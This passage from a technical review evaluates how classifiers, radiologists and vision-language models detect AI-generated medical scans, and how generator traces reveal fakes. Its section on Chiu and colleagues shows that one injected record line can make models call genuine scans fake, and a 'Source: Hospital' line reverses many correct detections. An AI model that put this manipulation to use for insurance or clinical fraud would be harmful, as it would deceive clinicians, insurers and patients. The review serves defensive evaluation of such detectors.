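To build RoentGen, the same researchers adapted Stable Diffusion with about 38,000 X-rays, each with the radiologist's written conclusion. They then ran what has become the usual test of such a generator:

1. They took the conclusions of 5,000 real X-rays that the generator had not seen, all from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from a Boston hospital.
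2. Software picked out the findings named in each conclusion, and these became the correct answers.
3. The generator made one image from each conclusion.
4. A classifier trained on real X-rays scored the generated images, and the researchers calculated an AUC for each finding.
5. The same classifier scored the 5,000 real X-rays for comparison.

These are the AUCs for seven of the ten findings:

| Finding | Real X-rays | RoentGen's X-rays |
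|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lung (pleural effusion) | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Fluid in the lung (oedema) | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Atelectasis | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Lung lesion | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Pneumonia | 0.60 | 0.47 |

For the first five findings, which the classifier detected best in real scans, the average AUC was 0.82 on real X-rays and 0.81 on generated ones. For lesions and pneumonia, the classifier did no better than chance on generated images, but it was also poor at detecting these in real patients.

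People who build generators reasonably report a high AUC here as a sign of quality, because it means the images show what the prompt described. It also means the classifier responds to generated disease much as it responds to real disease, so an insurer can read the same number as a measure of how reliably a forger gets the diagnosis he typed. A low AUC is harder to interpret, because either the generator or the classifier may have failed.

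Like any AUC, this one doesn't measure how many scans cross the threshold. If every generated scan scored 0.2 lower than its real counterpart, the AUC would be the same, but the classifier would report far fewer false diagnoses.

Higher agreement doesn't always mean better images. With one training setting, the average over the five findings was 0.84 after 1,000 training steps, higher than for real X-rays, but fell to 0.77 after 60,000 steps. Yet Chambon and colleagues looked at the images and judged that longer training had greatly improved them. One of their explanations is that a generator first draws every disease in an obvious form, then learns with more training to draw subtler cases that are harder to classify. A forger might therefore prefer the briefly trained generator, as long as no radiologist looks at the image.

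### Newer generators

The successor, RoentGen-v2, also takes the patient's age, sex and race from the prompt. Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, report an average AUC for disease classification of 0.81 on its images and 0.88 on real ones. Software that estimates sex from an X-ray matched the prompt on 100% of the generated images and was 97% accurate on real patients. For race, the figures were 98% and 95%.

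The researchers used this agreement as a filter. They kept a generated image only if three models' estimates of sex, race and age all matched the prompt. If an image failed, they tried up to three more times before abandoning the prompt. Of the 623,712 prompts, 565,154 produced an acceptable image.

Ji, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography*, trained a generator called ChexGen on about 960,000 X-rays with descriptions, most of which a language model had written from the disease labels. They then generated images from 3,500 real reports and compared a classifier's scores on each image with its scores on the real X-ray that the report described, which is a stricter test than checking agreement with a list of findings. The correlation was 0.59 for ChexGen, 0.45 for RoentGen and 0.21 for another generator, where 1 would be perfect. This is the comparison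 described in the results section, but the methods section instead describes a correlation between the scores and the true labels.

Under the first description, even a perfect generator would produce a correlation below 1, because a report doesn't specify the patient's build or the exact shape of the disease. The correlation between two real X-rays with matching reports would be a fairer upper limit. If the calculation pools all 14 findings, part of the 0.59 may arise because some findings score higher than others on nearly every scan.

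Ji and colleagues also had two radiologists rate how well 150 images from each generator matched their reports, on a scale from −2 to +2. One radiologist gave ChexGen an average of 1.41 and RoentGen 0.73, and the other gave them 0.49 and −0.14. Both rated ChexGen higher by 0.6 to 0.7 points, but their averages for the same images differed by about 0.9, so the absolute scores don't mean much.

### The prompt can be the wrong label

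A generated scan may not match its prompt. Schuit, Parra and Besa (2025), in *Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays*, checked this with a radiologist and two trainees, using 160 real X-rays, 160 from a GAN and 160 from RoentGen. Half of the images were labelled as showing one of four findings and half as free of it. The table gives the share of images on which the readers, on average, agreed with the label.

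| Finding | Real: present | Real: absent | RoentGen: present | RoentGen: absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 70% | 95% | 83% | 98% |
| Enlarged heart outline | 85% | 70% | 100% | 53% |
| Atelectasis | 48% | 63% | 92% | 22% |
| Lung opacity (a hazy or dense area) | 42% | 93% | 27% | 62% |

When the prompt was "No atelectasis", the readers saw atelectasis in 78% of the images. RoentGen seems to have generated images based on the disease name without accounting for the "no". Its images for "No pleural effusion" matched the prompt almost perfectly, perhaps because radiologists write that phrase far more often. If a test measured agreement with the prompt, a classifier that correctly reported atelectasis in these images would be marked wrong.

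Each percentage is based on about 20 images. The images were only 256 pixels across, which probably explains why the readers missed so many opacities in real scans. The differences between findings are still too large to ignore. Clinicians need to confirm at least a sample of the labels in any prompt-agreement test.

When a generated image does show the requested disease, people are in the same position as the classifier. In the experiment that RSNA announced, radiologists diagnosed both real and fake X-rays with about 92% accuracy, according to JUCM, an urgent care journal. They were much worse at the separate task of identifying the fakes.

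### Right anatomy, wrong texture

In *CheXGenBench*, Dutt, Sanchez and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of why classification still works when generated images replace real ones. They reversed the prompt-agreement test, training new models on images from 11 generators and testing them on 5,034 real X-rays. They did not run a classifier trained on real scans on the fakes, so their results are only indirect evidence of whether an existing product would accept a fake.

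Adding 20,000 generated X-rays to 20,000 real ones raised a classifier's average AUC from 0.73 to as much as 0.76, and the realism of the generated images hardly affected the gain. The researchers measured realism by FID, which compares the overall statistics of real and generated images, where lower is better. Images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 125 and those from Sana, a newer generator, scored 54, but the classifier reached 0.76 with either.

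Realism mattered a great deal for a model that outlines the collarbones. Trained on real images alone, the model scored 0.669 for overlap with the correct outline, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its score fell to 0.593 when Stable Diffusion 1.4's images were added, but was almost unchanged, at 0.667, with Sana's. The pattern was similar for a model that writes radiology reports.

Dutt and colleagues call this the texture-topology gap. They use "topology" for the large-scale layout of the image, such as the outline of the heart, the curve of the ribs or a dense patch in the lung, and "texture" for the grain of the bone, the finest branches of the blood vessels and the noise from the X-ray detector. Generators get the layout right but make bones look smooth and waxy. A classifier can recognise an enlarged heart from its outline, but a model that traces the edge of a bone needs the sharp detail.

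This is plausible given how researchers prepare images. In the RoentGen test, the software shrank each image from 512 to 224 pixels across before classifying it, which merged about five pixels into one and removed much of the fine texture from both real and generated scans.

But the direct evidence is weak because it comes from looking at example images. Software drew the collarbone outlines used for training, and it may have drawn them less accurately on waxy images. Those errors would hurt the outlining model even if the lost texture itself did not. Smoothing real X-rays and repeating the experiments would show whether lost texture is enough to produce the pattern.

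The explanation may not apply to mammograms, where calcium deposits are themselves fine detail. A classifier's AUC for masses fell below chance on Bertrand and Cardei's reconstructed mammogram crops, which is a reason for caution.

Good anatomy also isn't sufficient, because a classifier can't learn to recognise pneumonia from images labelled "pneumonia" that don't show it. Dutt and colleagues trained classifiers on 20,000 generated images and no real ones. With Sana's images, the AUC on real X-rays averaged 0.73 across the 14 labels, the same as with real training images. With images from three much larger generators, it averaged between 0.46 and 0.54, about chance. Those three generators' images barely matched their prompts, scoring 0.04 to 0.12 on a measure of agreement between image and prompt, compared with 0.70 for Sana's.

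### What training results imply about the difference

Folguera-Profitós (2026) reviewed 160 studies of synthetic medical images for the journal *JMIR AI*. Models trained only on synthetic images generally did worse than models trained on real ones, with a median loss of 10.2% in overlap for outlining tasks, which suggests that generated and real scans are not interchangeable for a classifier. Adding synthetic images to real training data raised the AUC by a median of 4.0% and accuracy by 4.3%.

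Generated scans therefore seem to carry most, but not all, of the signs of disease that a classifier uses. The size of the gap is uncertain. The review judged only 60 of the 160 studies to be at low risk of bias. Because 119 of the 160 used GANs, the medians are weak evidence about the newest diffusion models. Researchers are also less likely to publish a generator that didn't help, which would make the gains look larger than they are.

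Moroianu and colleagues trained one classifier on about 66,000 real X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and another on 565,000 generated X-rays only. On new scans from the same hospital as the real X-rays, the first had an AUC of 0.772 and the second 0.756. On four other collections, the AUC of the classifier trained on real X-rays fell to between 0.641 and 0.721. Changing hospitals therefore lowered its AUC three to eight times as much as replacing its training images with fakes, although differences in how the collections label disease account for some of that. The generated set was more than eight times as large as the real one, which probably hid part of the difference in quality.

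Odd scores from a hospital's classifier are unlikely to be a reliable sign of a fake scan, because a new scanner is at least as likely to cause them.

### The missing test of commercial products

Nearly all of this evidence comes from research classifiers. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared 1,059 AI devices for radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. Searches of the web and PubMed found no published test of a cleared product on generated radiographs, though vendors may have run such tests privately. The AI models in RSNA's experiment were four general-purpose chatbots.

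Independent comparisons of commercial devices are feasible. AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection* describes a study in which researchers ran seven of them on chest X-rays and found substantial differences in sensitivity and specificity. Since the devices differ that much on real patients, one device's response to fakes would be a poor guide to another's.

The closest published design is Ji and colleagues' test for bias. They trained a classifier on real X-rays, then tested it on 2,415 real scans and on a generated set with the same findings and mix of patients. Its performance on the two sets had a correlation of 0.930 across age groups and 0.831 across combinations of sex, race and age. A correlation shows only that the classifier did relatively well and badly on the same groups, and it would be just as high if the classifier detected half as much disease in every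 group of generated patients.

A test for buyers could keep the matched sets and compare alarm rates instead:

1. Choose the findings that the product reports, and collect real scans with and without each one. The diagnoses should come from CT or an expert panel, and the scans should not have been in the product's training data.
2. Generate a counterpart to each real scan from its report, using several generators. Some images should come from text alone and some from a real normal X-ray plus text, since *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* found that the second method produces images statistically closer to real ones. Existing collections such as SynthCheX, which *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026) used to test detectors, could supply more.
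3. Have radiologists read both sets without knowing which is which, and record what each image shows.
4. Put both sets through the product in the same file format and at the vendor's own threshold. Count alarms, and count any scans that the product refuses to process.

Suppose the product flags 170 of 200 real pneumothorax scans (85%) and 164 of 200 generated ones (82%). With 200 scans in each set, the margin of error on the difference is about seven points, so the three-point gap could easily be due to chance. The buyer can conclude that the product reports a pneumothorax in fabricated scans about as often as in real ones.

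If the rate on generated scans were only 50%, the radiologists' readings would help explain why. If they saw a pneumothorax in nearly all of the generated scans, the product relies on some feature of real scans that the generator failed to reproduce. If they saw it in about half, the generator often failed to produce the disease, and the product read the images correctly. A rate of 95% would suggest that the generator exaggerates the disease. The healthy scans need the same comparison, since a product that raises more alarms on generated healthy lungs than on real ones may be reacting to the generator's texture.

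## Asking the diagnostic model whether a scan is real

A diagnostic model that scores a fabricated scan like a real one might still contain some clue that the scan is unusual. Using that clue would be convenient because the hospital or insurer already has the model. But an ordinary classifier can't directly answer whether a scan is real, and the newer models that can answer in words are often wrong.

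### A fixed list of answers

A classifier trained on 14 findings outputs 14 scores for any image it receives. If it scores each finding separately, low scores on all 14 mean that it detected none of those findings, but they don't show whether the image is a scan of a patient.

Many classifiers instead choose one answer from a list. They convert the logits z₁ to z_K into shares that add up to 1, using a formula called softmax:

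p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K))

Suppose a classifier chooses between normal, pneumonia and tuberculosis, and its logits for a scan are 2, 0.5 and −1. Softmax gives "normal" 79%. For another image the logits are −4, −5.5 and −7, which indicate very little evidence for any of the three. Softmax still gives "normal" 79%, because it depends only on the differences between the logits, which are the same for both images.

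*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that drafts radiology reports. Its developers gave it a synthetic X-ray containing an apple-shaped opacity, and it confidently labelled the apple a prosthesis. They attribute the error to the model substituting the closest concept it has learned. Ordinary mistakes in a clinic cause the same problem. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) points out that software for retinal photographs can still return a disease probability when someone accidentally sends it a chest X-ray.

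Adding "fabricated" to the list of answers would mean training the model on examples of fakes, which amounts to building a detector.

### Scores for unusual inputs

An indirect way to check whether a scan is real is to measure how much it differs from the images the classifier learned from, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection. Many of these methods work on a classifier that is already trained and need no examples of fakes.

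The simplest method flags a scan when the model's confidence, measured as its largest softmax share, falls below a threshold. It would fail to separate the two images in the example above, since both get 79%.

The other common method looks inside the network. Before a network computes its logits, it reduces the image to a list of numbers called features, h(x). The developer calculates the average feature list μ_k of the training images for each disease k, and a matrix Σ_k that records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The distance of a new scan from disease k is then

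d_k(x) = (h(x) − μ_k)ᵀ Σ_k⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_k)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, and the scan's score is its distance from the nearest disease. Suppose there are only two independent features, one that typically differs from its average by 2 and another that typically differs by 0.5. A scan that is off by 1 on both has a distance of (1/2)² + (1/0.5)² = 4.25, of which 4 comes from the feature that varies less.

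In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) compared these methods on skin photographs and breast ultrasound images. They trained classifiers only on images without rulers or written annotations, then tested whether each score could pick out the 478 images that had them. The confidence score had an AUC of 0.49 to 0.56, close to chance, while the distance score had an AUC of 0.72 to 0.77.

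To find out why confidence did so badly, they covered each ruler or annotation with pixels from the same image and ran the classifier again. In some cases the classifier was more confident with the ruler than without it. One likely reason is that an unfamiliar object can happen to resemble a pattern the classifier associates with a disease.

The distance score was worse than confidence at picking out wrong diagnoses, with an AUC of 0.52 to 0.62 compared with 0.62 to 0.66. Anthony and Kamnitsas therefore recommend using both.

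In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) tested 24 such methods on microscope images of tumour cells, video frames from gallbladder surgery, and brain MRI. The unusual images, such as cells from other cancers or brains with strokes, were fairly similar to the training images. Averaged over the three tasks, the confidence score had an AUC of 0.53 and the distance score 0.79. Methods that use the raw logits avoid the flaw in softmax, but two of them scored only 0.49.

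A classifier's confidence can mislead because it can be higher on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. When the surgery classifier reported a grasper (a gripping instrument), its average confidence was 79% on familiar video and 94% on frames from robotic kidney operations on pigs, which it had never seen.

The best method, with an average AUC of 0.96, combined distances from several layers of the network, including early ones that respond to edges and colours. It did much worse on images of a different type of tumour cell taken at the same institution with the same scanner as the training images. Gutbrod and colleagues concluded that its success depends heavily on detecting differences in how the images were made. It also needed example unusual images to weight the layers, which someone expecting an unknown forgery wouldn't have.

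Detection may be especially hard for chest X-rays. The 2024 survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* cites a comparison in which the distance score did far worse on X-rays than on everyday photographs when the unusual images differed in content. The proposed explanation is that diseases overlap more in a network's features than everyday objects do.

### Why a good fake looks usual

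These scores should detect a crude fake, such as an X-ray with an apple in it, but they may miss a good one because developers of image generators try to match the statistics of real images.

They often measure their progress by FID, the measure of realism that Dutt and colleagues used, which has the same ingredients as the distance score:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr( Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½ )

Here μ_r and Σ_r are the mean and covariance of a network's features over the real images, μ_g and Σ_g are the same for the generated images, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A low FID means that the generated images' features, as a group, are close to those of real scans.

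*Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (July 2026) measured how close fake X-rays can come to real ones. The researchers used OpenAI's gpt-image-2 to add disease to real normal X-rays. The edited images had an FID of 53 from 320 real diseased X-rays, while two random halves of the real set had an average FID of 43 from each other. The true gap is somewhat wider than 10, because FID runs higher in small samples and each half had only 160 images. Images that the same generator made from text alone had an FID of 118 from the real set.

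FID describes groups of images, so single images can still look odd. An edited scan has a further advantage because most of it is genuine. The edit moves its features towards a disease that the classifier already knows, so it resembles the tumour cells that Gutbrod and colleagues' best method failed on. However, genuine X-rays from a newly installed scanner may well be flagged.

*MiraGe* (2025), a paper on detecting generated images, distinguishes that task from out-of-distribution detection. Out-of-distribution methods look for anything that departs from the training data, including corrupted files and unknown objects, while a detector of generated images looks for the traces a generator leaves. Neither Gutbrod and colleagues nor Anthony and Kamnitsas tested generated scans. They tested the scores on rulers, strokes and unfamiliar cells, and an AUC of 0.79 on those is no reason to expect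 the same on forgeries.

### Radiologists and chatbots on the same X-rays

A user can upload an X-ray to a vision-language model, ask whether it is real or AI-generated, and get an answer. An experiment that RSNA announced in March 2026 measured how well radiologists and four chatbots answer this question.

Tordjman and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging*, ran the experiment between April and August 2025. The 17 radiologists worked at 12 centres in six countries and had up to 40 years' experience. In the first phase, they rated the quality of 154 X-rays of various parts of the body and gave diagnoses, without knowing the purpose of the study. Half of the X-rays came from patients and half from GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. In the second phase, they were told that some were fake and sorted them into real and generated. The third phase repeated the sorting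 with 110 chest X-rays, half of them from RoentGen. The two sets make up the 264 images reported in the press.

Those accounts describe the result of the first phase differently. RSNA wrote that "only 41% spontaneously identified AI-generated images", which could easily be misread as a share of the images. According to the paper's abstract, 7 of the 17 radiologists (41%) noticed that the collection contained AI-generated X-rays. The figure doesn't measure how many of the 77 fakes any of them recognised.

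These results are for the GPT-4o set, after the radiologists knew about the fakes. The models' intervals are based on the number of images. Guessing would give 50%.

| Who judged | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 17 radiologists, on average | 75% | 68% to 81% |
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 79% to 90% |
| GPT-5 | 82.5% | 76% to 88% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 59.1% | 51% to 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 56.5% | 49% to 64% |

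Individual radiologists ranged from 58% to 92%. Years of experience made no difference, though specialists in bones and joints did better than the others.

Average accuracy doesn't show how the errors split between missed fakes and genuine X-rays judged to be fake. Tordjman told Hall (2026), in *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?*, that experts missed one in five AI-generated X-rays. If this refers to the GPT-4o set, the radiologists caught about 80% of the fakes. Their average accuracy of 75% would then imply that they recognised only about 70% of the genuine X-rays and wrongly judged the other 30% to be fake.

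On the RoentGen set, the radiologists averaged 70%, with a confidence interval of 62% to 78%. RSNA's press release reports 62% to 78% as the range of individual scores, probably by mistake. The four models ranged from 52% to 89%. GPT-4o fell to 75.5%, so a different model had the top score.

The results don't establish that GPT-4o recognises its own images. Its lead on those images would fit that explanation, as would the good result of GPT-5, which comes from the same company. But the difference between GPT-4o's two scores is just about small enough to be chance, and the RoentGen set also differed in containing only chest images. Even on its own images, GPT-4o got 23 of 154 wrong.

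The radiologists also named the features that revealed the fakes. According to Hall, the most common were overly smooth bones with an outer layer of uniform thickness (47% of cases), uniform grain or noise (35%) and slightly unnatural soft tissue (30%). Tordjman also lists very straight spines, overly symmetrical lungs, blood vessels that are too regular, and clean fractures that often break only one side of the bone. Dutt and colleagues noticed smooth bones in images from other generators too.

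The researchers acknowledged that updates could remove these cues, and that using GPT-4o as both generator and judge is a limitation. The study also covered only X-rays, half of the images were fake, and the radiologists had already seen the GPT-4o set in the first phase. For an insurer who rarely receives a fake, nearly all the scans that the same readers flagged would be genuine.

### Other radiologists, other fakes

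In *Eyes Tell the Truth*, Wong, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 16 radiologists on 30 real chest X-rays and 30 generated by RoentGen, in an experiment called GazeVal. The radiologists first diagnosed all 60 without knowing about the fakes. Their diagnoses agreed with the written reports on 55% of the real X-rays and 59% of the generated ones, a difference that could be chance. About ten days later, the researchers told them about the fakes, and they correctly identified 86% of the real images and 74% of the generated ones.

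According to the abstract, radiologists identified 96.6% of the generated images as fake. That figure appears to come from a vote among all 16, which was right on 58 of 60 images (96.7%). Few hospitals can have 16 radiologists read one X-ray, so 74% is the more realistic figure. Another radiologist had removed the least realistic images beforehand, which made the task harder than it would be with RoentGen's unfiltered output.

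The evidence is mixed for Wong and colleagues' conclusion that fakes showing a disease are easier to spot than normal ones. The radiologists caught 75.4% of the normal fakes, compared with 87.5% of those with fluid around the lung, 81.3% of those with an enlarged heart and 75.0% of those with pneumonia. The paper gives no figure for atelectasis, but the overall rate was 74%, so the radiologists must have done worse on it than on any other group.

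The most recent comparison, the July 2026 study mentioned above, used newer generators. Four radiologists judged 320 real X-rays showing disease, mixed with 1,280 fakes from gpt-image-2 and Google's gemini-3-pro-image-preview. They caught 45.0% of the fakes and accepted 92.4% of the real X-rays.

| How the fake was made | Fakes recognised, gpt-image-2 | Fakes recognised, gemini-3-pro-image-preview |
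|---|---|---|
| From text alone | 48.7% | 63.5% |
| From text and a real normal X-ray | 30.2% | 37.8% |

The 45% detection rate is far below the 80% that Tordjman's figures suggest, but part of the difference is caution. These four radiologists wrongly called only 7.6% of the genuine X-rays fake, while the 17 in the earlier study seem to have wrongly called about 30% fake. Averaging the success rates on real and fake images accounts for this caution, and gives 68.7% for the newer fakes against about 75% for the older ones. The newer fakes still seem harder to spot, but by less than the detection rates alone suggest.

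Agreement between the four radiologists was also poor, especially on fakes that started from a real X-ray. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.13. When each radiologist later saw the fakes they had missed beside a real X-ray showing the disease, recognition rose to 79% for gpt-image-2 and 84% for Google's model, where guessing would give 50%. Insurers and journal reviewers usually don't have a real X-ray for comparison.

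There is less evidence for other types of scan. In a July 2026 study by Robert Cronshaw and Michelle Williams of the University of Edinburgh, radiologists correctly identified about 75% of AI-generated images and found CT and MRI harder than X-rays, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images*. The breast radiologists in Zhou and colleagues' study varied even more widely on altered mammograms.

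### Models released since GPT-5

Wong, Tliba and colleagues (*GazeVaLM*, April 2026) gave what appear to be the same 60 chest X-rays to six chatbots, five of them released after GPT-5. They told each model that some images were synthetic, then asked whether each image was real, which visual cues supported that answer, and how confident the model was on a scale from 1 (very low) to 4 (very high). They started a new chat for each image.

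| Who judged | Accuracy | Images right, of 60 | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 Thinking | 71.7% | 43 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.7% | 40 | 3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking | 65.0% | 39 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4.1 | 58.3% | 35 | 3.7 |
| Llama 4 | 55.0% | 33 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 50.0% | 30 | 3.1 |
| 16 radiologists, on average | 80.1% | | |

With only 60 images, the margins of error are wide. GPT 5.2's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 82%, and the scores of Grok, Llama and DeepSeek are consistent with guessing. The models' confidence ratings were of little use for judging accuracy. Grok's ratings were almost as high as Gemini's, and both were higher than those of GPT 5.2, which was right more often.

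GPT 5.2 scored lower than the 82.5% GPT-5 reached in the earlier experiment, but the two models judged different fakes, so this isn't evidence of a decline. All six models date from 2025 and their makers have since released stronger ones, so a buyer should repeat the test on the current version.

A medical model may do no better, and the wording of the question matters. In *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (October 2026), Google's medical model MedGemma 1.5 rated the technical quality of chest X-rays as adequate for 74.7% of genuine images, 66.8% of fakes from one generator and 53.1% of fakes from another. The rate was only 47.5% for genuine X-rays taken at the bedside with a portable machine, so a hospital that used quality to detect fakes would reject real X-rays of its sickest patients more often than the fakes.

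The researchers also trained a small classifier to separate real scans from fake ones using only MedGemma's quality ratings. It caught at most 2% of the fakes, while a similar classifier given the model's internal features did far better.

They then used MedForge-Reasoner, a vision-language model trained to detect medical forgeries, to classify whole images as real or fake. It classified 178 of 300 genuine X-rays as fake and 127 of 300 fakes from one generator as real, which is slightly worse than chance overall. Its training concentrated on local edits, which may explain why it failed on wholly generated scans, but a buyer could easily assume that a medical forgery model detects both.

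### When the record changes the verdict

In practice, an image usually comes with a patient record, and a model that reads both can base its verdict on either. Chiu and colleagues (June 2026) measured how much the record matters by keeping the image the same and changing one line of text.

They used 500 pairs of real and edited images from NIH-CXR14, 500 pairs of skin photographs and 200 pairs of children's chest X-rays. Each of 17 models judged every image under five conditions:

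- the image alone
- the image with a basic record (patient details and diagnosis)
- the same record with "Source: Hospital" added
- the same record with "Source: AI-preprocessed" added
- the same record with a source line stating that Google's Nano Banana had edited the image

The prompt asked the model to check the image's texture, noise, edges, anatomy and colour, and to look for contradictions. The model then gave a final answer based on all the information it had, followed by a verdict on the image alone.

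The Nano Banana line reduced accuracy on authentic images by 61.1 percentage points on average. On NIH-CXR14, the share of real X-rays recognised as real fell from 97.6% to 0.0% for MedGemma-27B and from 100.0% to 7.6% for the smaller MedGemma-4B. Google's Gemini models also fell to nearly zero. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. The larger Qwen3-VL model's accuracy collapsed on all three collections, while the smaller version did much better.

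The phrase "AI-preprocessed" did less damage but still turned some correct answers into wrong ones. A genuine scan could truthfully carry that label, for example if software had used AI to reduce its noise.

Many models did poorly on edited images even without any text. The 8B version of InternVL-3.5, an openly available general model, recognised 32.4% of the edited skin photographs, and the 14B version recognised 9.6%. Adding the basic record lowered these rates to 10.0% and 0.6%. Adding the Nano Banana line as well raised the detection of edited images by about 60 percentage points on average, but only because the label happened to be true.

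Given these low rates, the high scores on real images don't show that the models can detect fakes, because a model that answers "real" to nearly everything will also recognise nearly 100% of authentic X-rays. The low rates may partly result from how Chiu and colleagues made the test, since Gemini-2.5-Pro screened the edited images for realism and was then one of the models tested on spotting the edits.

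Each answer included a verdict on the image and a final verdict, and comparing the two gives some idea of where the text had its effect. When the label changed the final verdict on a real image, the general and commercial models often kept their verdict on the image, so the text had outweighed it. In the medical models, the two verdicts tended to change together. Asking a medical model for a separate opinion on the image would therefore give a user little independent information, because the model had already read the label.

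An obvious objection to calling all this a failure is that the models responded reasonably to false information from the researchers. If a record states that someone edited the image with AI, a sensible person would believe it. The models were supposed to weigh all the evidence, and the label was by far the most specific evidence available.

The objection is right about the Nano Banana line, which Chiu and colleagues present as an extreme test. It is less convincing for "AI-preprocessed", which is not evidence of fraud. It also doesn't address the practical problem that the model cannot check who wrote the line, so anyone who can edit the record can make a genuine claim look fraudulent without altering the scan.

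A forger would presumably write "Source: Hospital" instead. Adding that label changed the average results very little, mainly because most models were already missing the fakes. Among the few edited images that models had caught with the basic record, the hospital label reversed 46% to 75% of the verdicts, depending on the collection. Akbasli and colleagues found a similar dependence on text when they placed false reports inside brain scans.

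### The proposed remedy and how it was scored

Chiu and colleagues propose a procedure that they call Shortcut-Aware Visual Commitment. It leaves the model as it is and adds steps around it:

1. A second language model, GPT-5-mini in their test, reads the record and flags any field that could settle the verdict without the image.
2. The software replaces the flagged values with "Unknown" and asks the original model again. If the verdict changes, the field counts as a confirmed shortcut.
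3. The original model judges the image with no record at all and states its confidence.
4. If no shortcut was confirmed, or if confidence in the image was high, the verdict on the image stands. Otherwise the procedure uses the verdict from the cleaned record.

They compared this with judging the image alone and with simply instructing the model to ignore the source line.

| Model and label | Collection | Images | Told to ignore the label | Image alone | Full procedure |
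|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B, Nano Banana | NIH-CXR14 | 488 | 17.2% | 91.8% | 99.2% |
| MedGemma-27B, Nano Banana | Skin | 500 | 1.8% | 92.6% | 99.8% |
| MedGemma-27B, Nano Banana | Children's X-rays | 198 | 28.3% | 96.5% | 100.0% |
| Lingshu-7B, AI-preprocessed | NIH-CXR14 | 44 | 11.4% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Lingshu-7B, AI-preprocessed | Skin | 93 | 15.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Lingshu-7B, AI-preprocessed | Children's X-rays | 86 | 51.2% | 81.4% | 81.4% |

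Instructing the model to ignore the label, the first thing most people would try, clearly doesn't work. The scores for the full procedure are harder to interpret because Chiu and colleagues calculated them only on images that the model had classified correctly with the basic record and incorrectly once the label was added, so accuracy before the remedy was 0% by design.

For MedGemma on NIH-CXR14, that subset contained only real X-rays. The model had recognised 488 of 500 real images (97.6%) and then got all 488 wrong, and the subset holds exactly 488 images. A program that always answered "real" would have scored 100%, slightly better than the procedure. The other MedGemma subsets, 500 skin photographs and 198 children's X-rays, probably have nearly the same composition, since those collections held 500 and 200 real images.

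The procedure therefore seems to correct most cases where a label led the model to call a real scan fake, but the table contains almost no evidence on whether it catches fakes. It usually falls back on the model's judgement of the image alone, and many models judged edited scans poorly that way.

For Lingshu-7B, an open medical model, the subsets contained only images where adding "AI-preprocessed" had turned a right answer into a wrong one. Yet replacing the label with "Unknown" restored the right answer in only 18% to 20% of cases. Perhaps "Source: Unknown" also makes the model more likely to call a scan fake, or perhaps its answers vary from one run to the next. Deleting the line and asking the same question several times would help to tell these explanations apart.

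A fairer test would run the procedure on all the real and edited images, under every label, and report false alarms and missed fakes separately. It would also compare the procedure with simply withholding the record from the model that judges the image. On Lingshu's subsets, withholding the record worked exactly as well as the full procedure, and it needs only one question per scan.

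## Choosing a separate detector for fabricated scans

Developers usually train a separate detector on genuine and fake images, and the training rewards it for using any difference between the two. The detector may learn the traces that generators leave. It may also learn something accidental, such as which hospital the genuine scans came from, and its test results can look equally good either way.

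### What gives a fabricated scan away

Software can describe any image as a sum of waves, from slow changes in brightness across the whole picture to changes from one pixel to the next. In genuine images, the strength of these waves falls smoothly as the frequency rises. Generators disturb this pattern because most of them produce a small grid of numbers and then enlarge it. The simplest way to enlarge a row of pixels is to repeat each value, so that 10, 14, 13 becomes 10, 10, 14, 14, 13, 13. The differences between neighbours are 0, 4, 0, −1, 0. Every other difference is zero, a pattern that no scanner produces. Generators smooth most of this away, but usually not all of it.

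*Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) isolated the effect by passing real images through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which left the content the same. The rebuilt images had an abnormal rise at the highest frequencies, and part of it survived fairly heavy JPEG compression. *CTForensics* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that generated CT slices had streaks and uneven energy at high frequencies. The pattern differed between generators, so a detector that memorises one generator's pattern may miss another's.

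Noise is another cue, because the noise in a forged tumour comes from a generator and may not match that of the tissue around it. Each pixel on a camera's sensor has slight quirks that recur in every photograph, so forensic software can look for a patch where they are missing. A CT scanner instead measures X-rays from many angles and calculates the image from them, which spreads the noise of each measurement across the slice. *Back-in-Time Diffusion* (Grabovski, Yasur and colleagues, 2024) attributes the poor performance of photographic forensics on medical images to differences of this sort in how the images are made.

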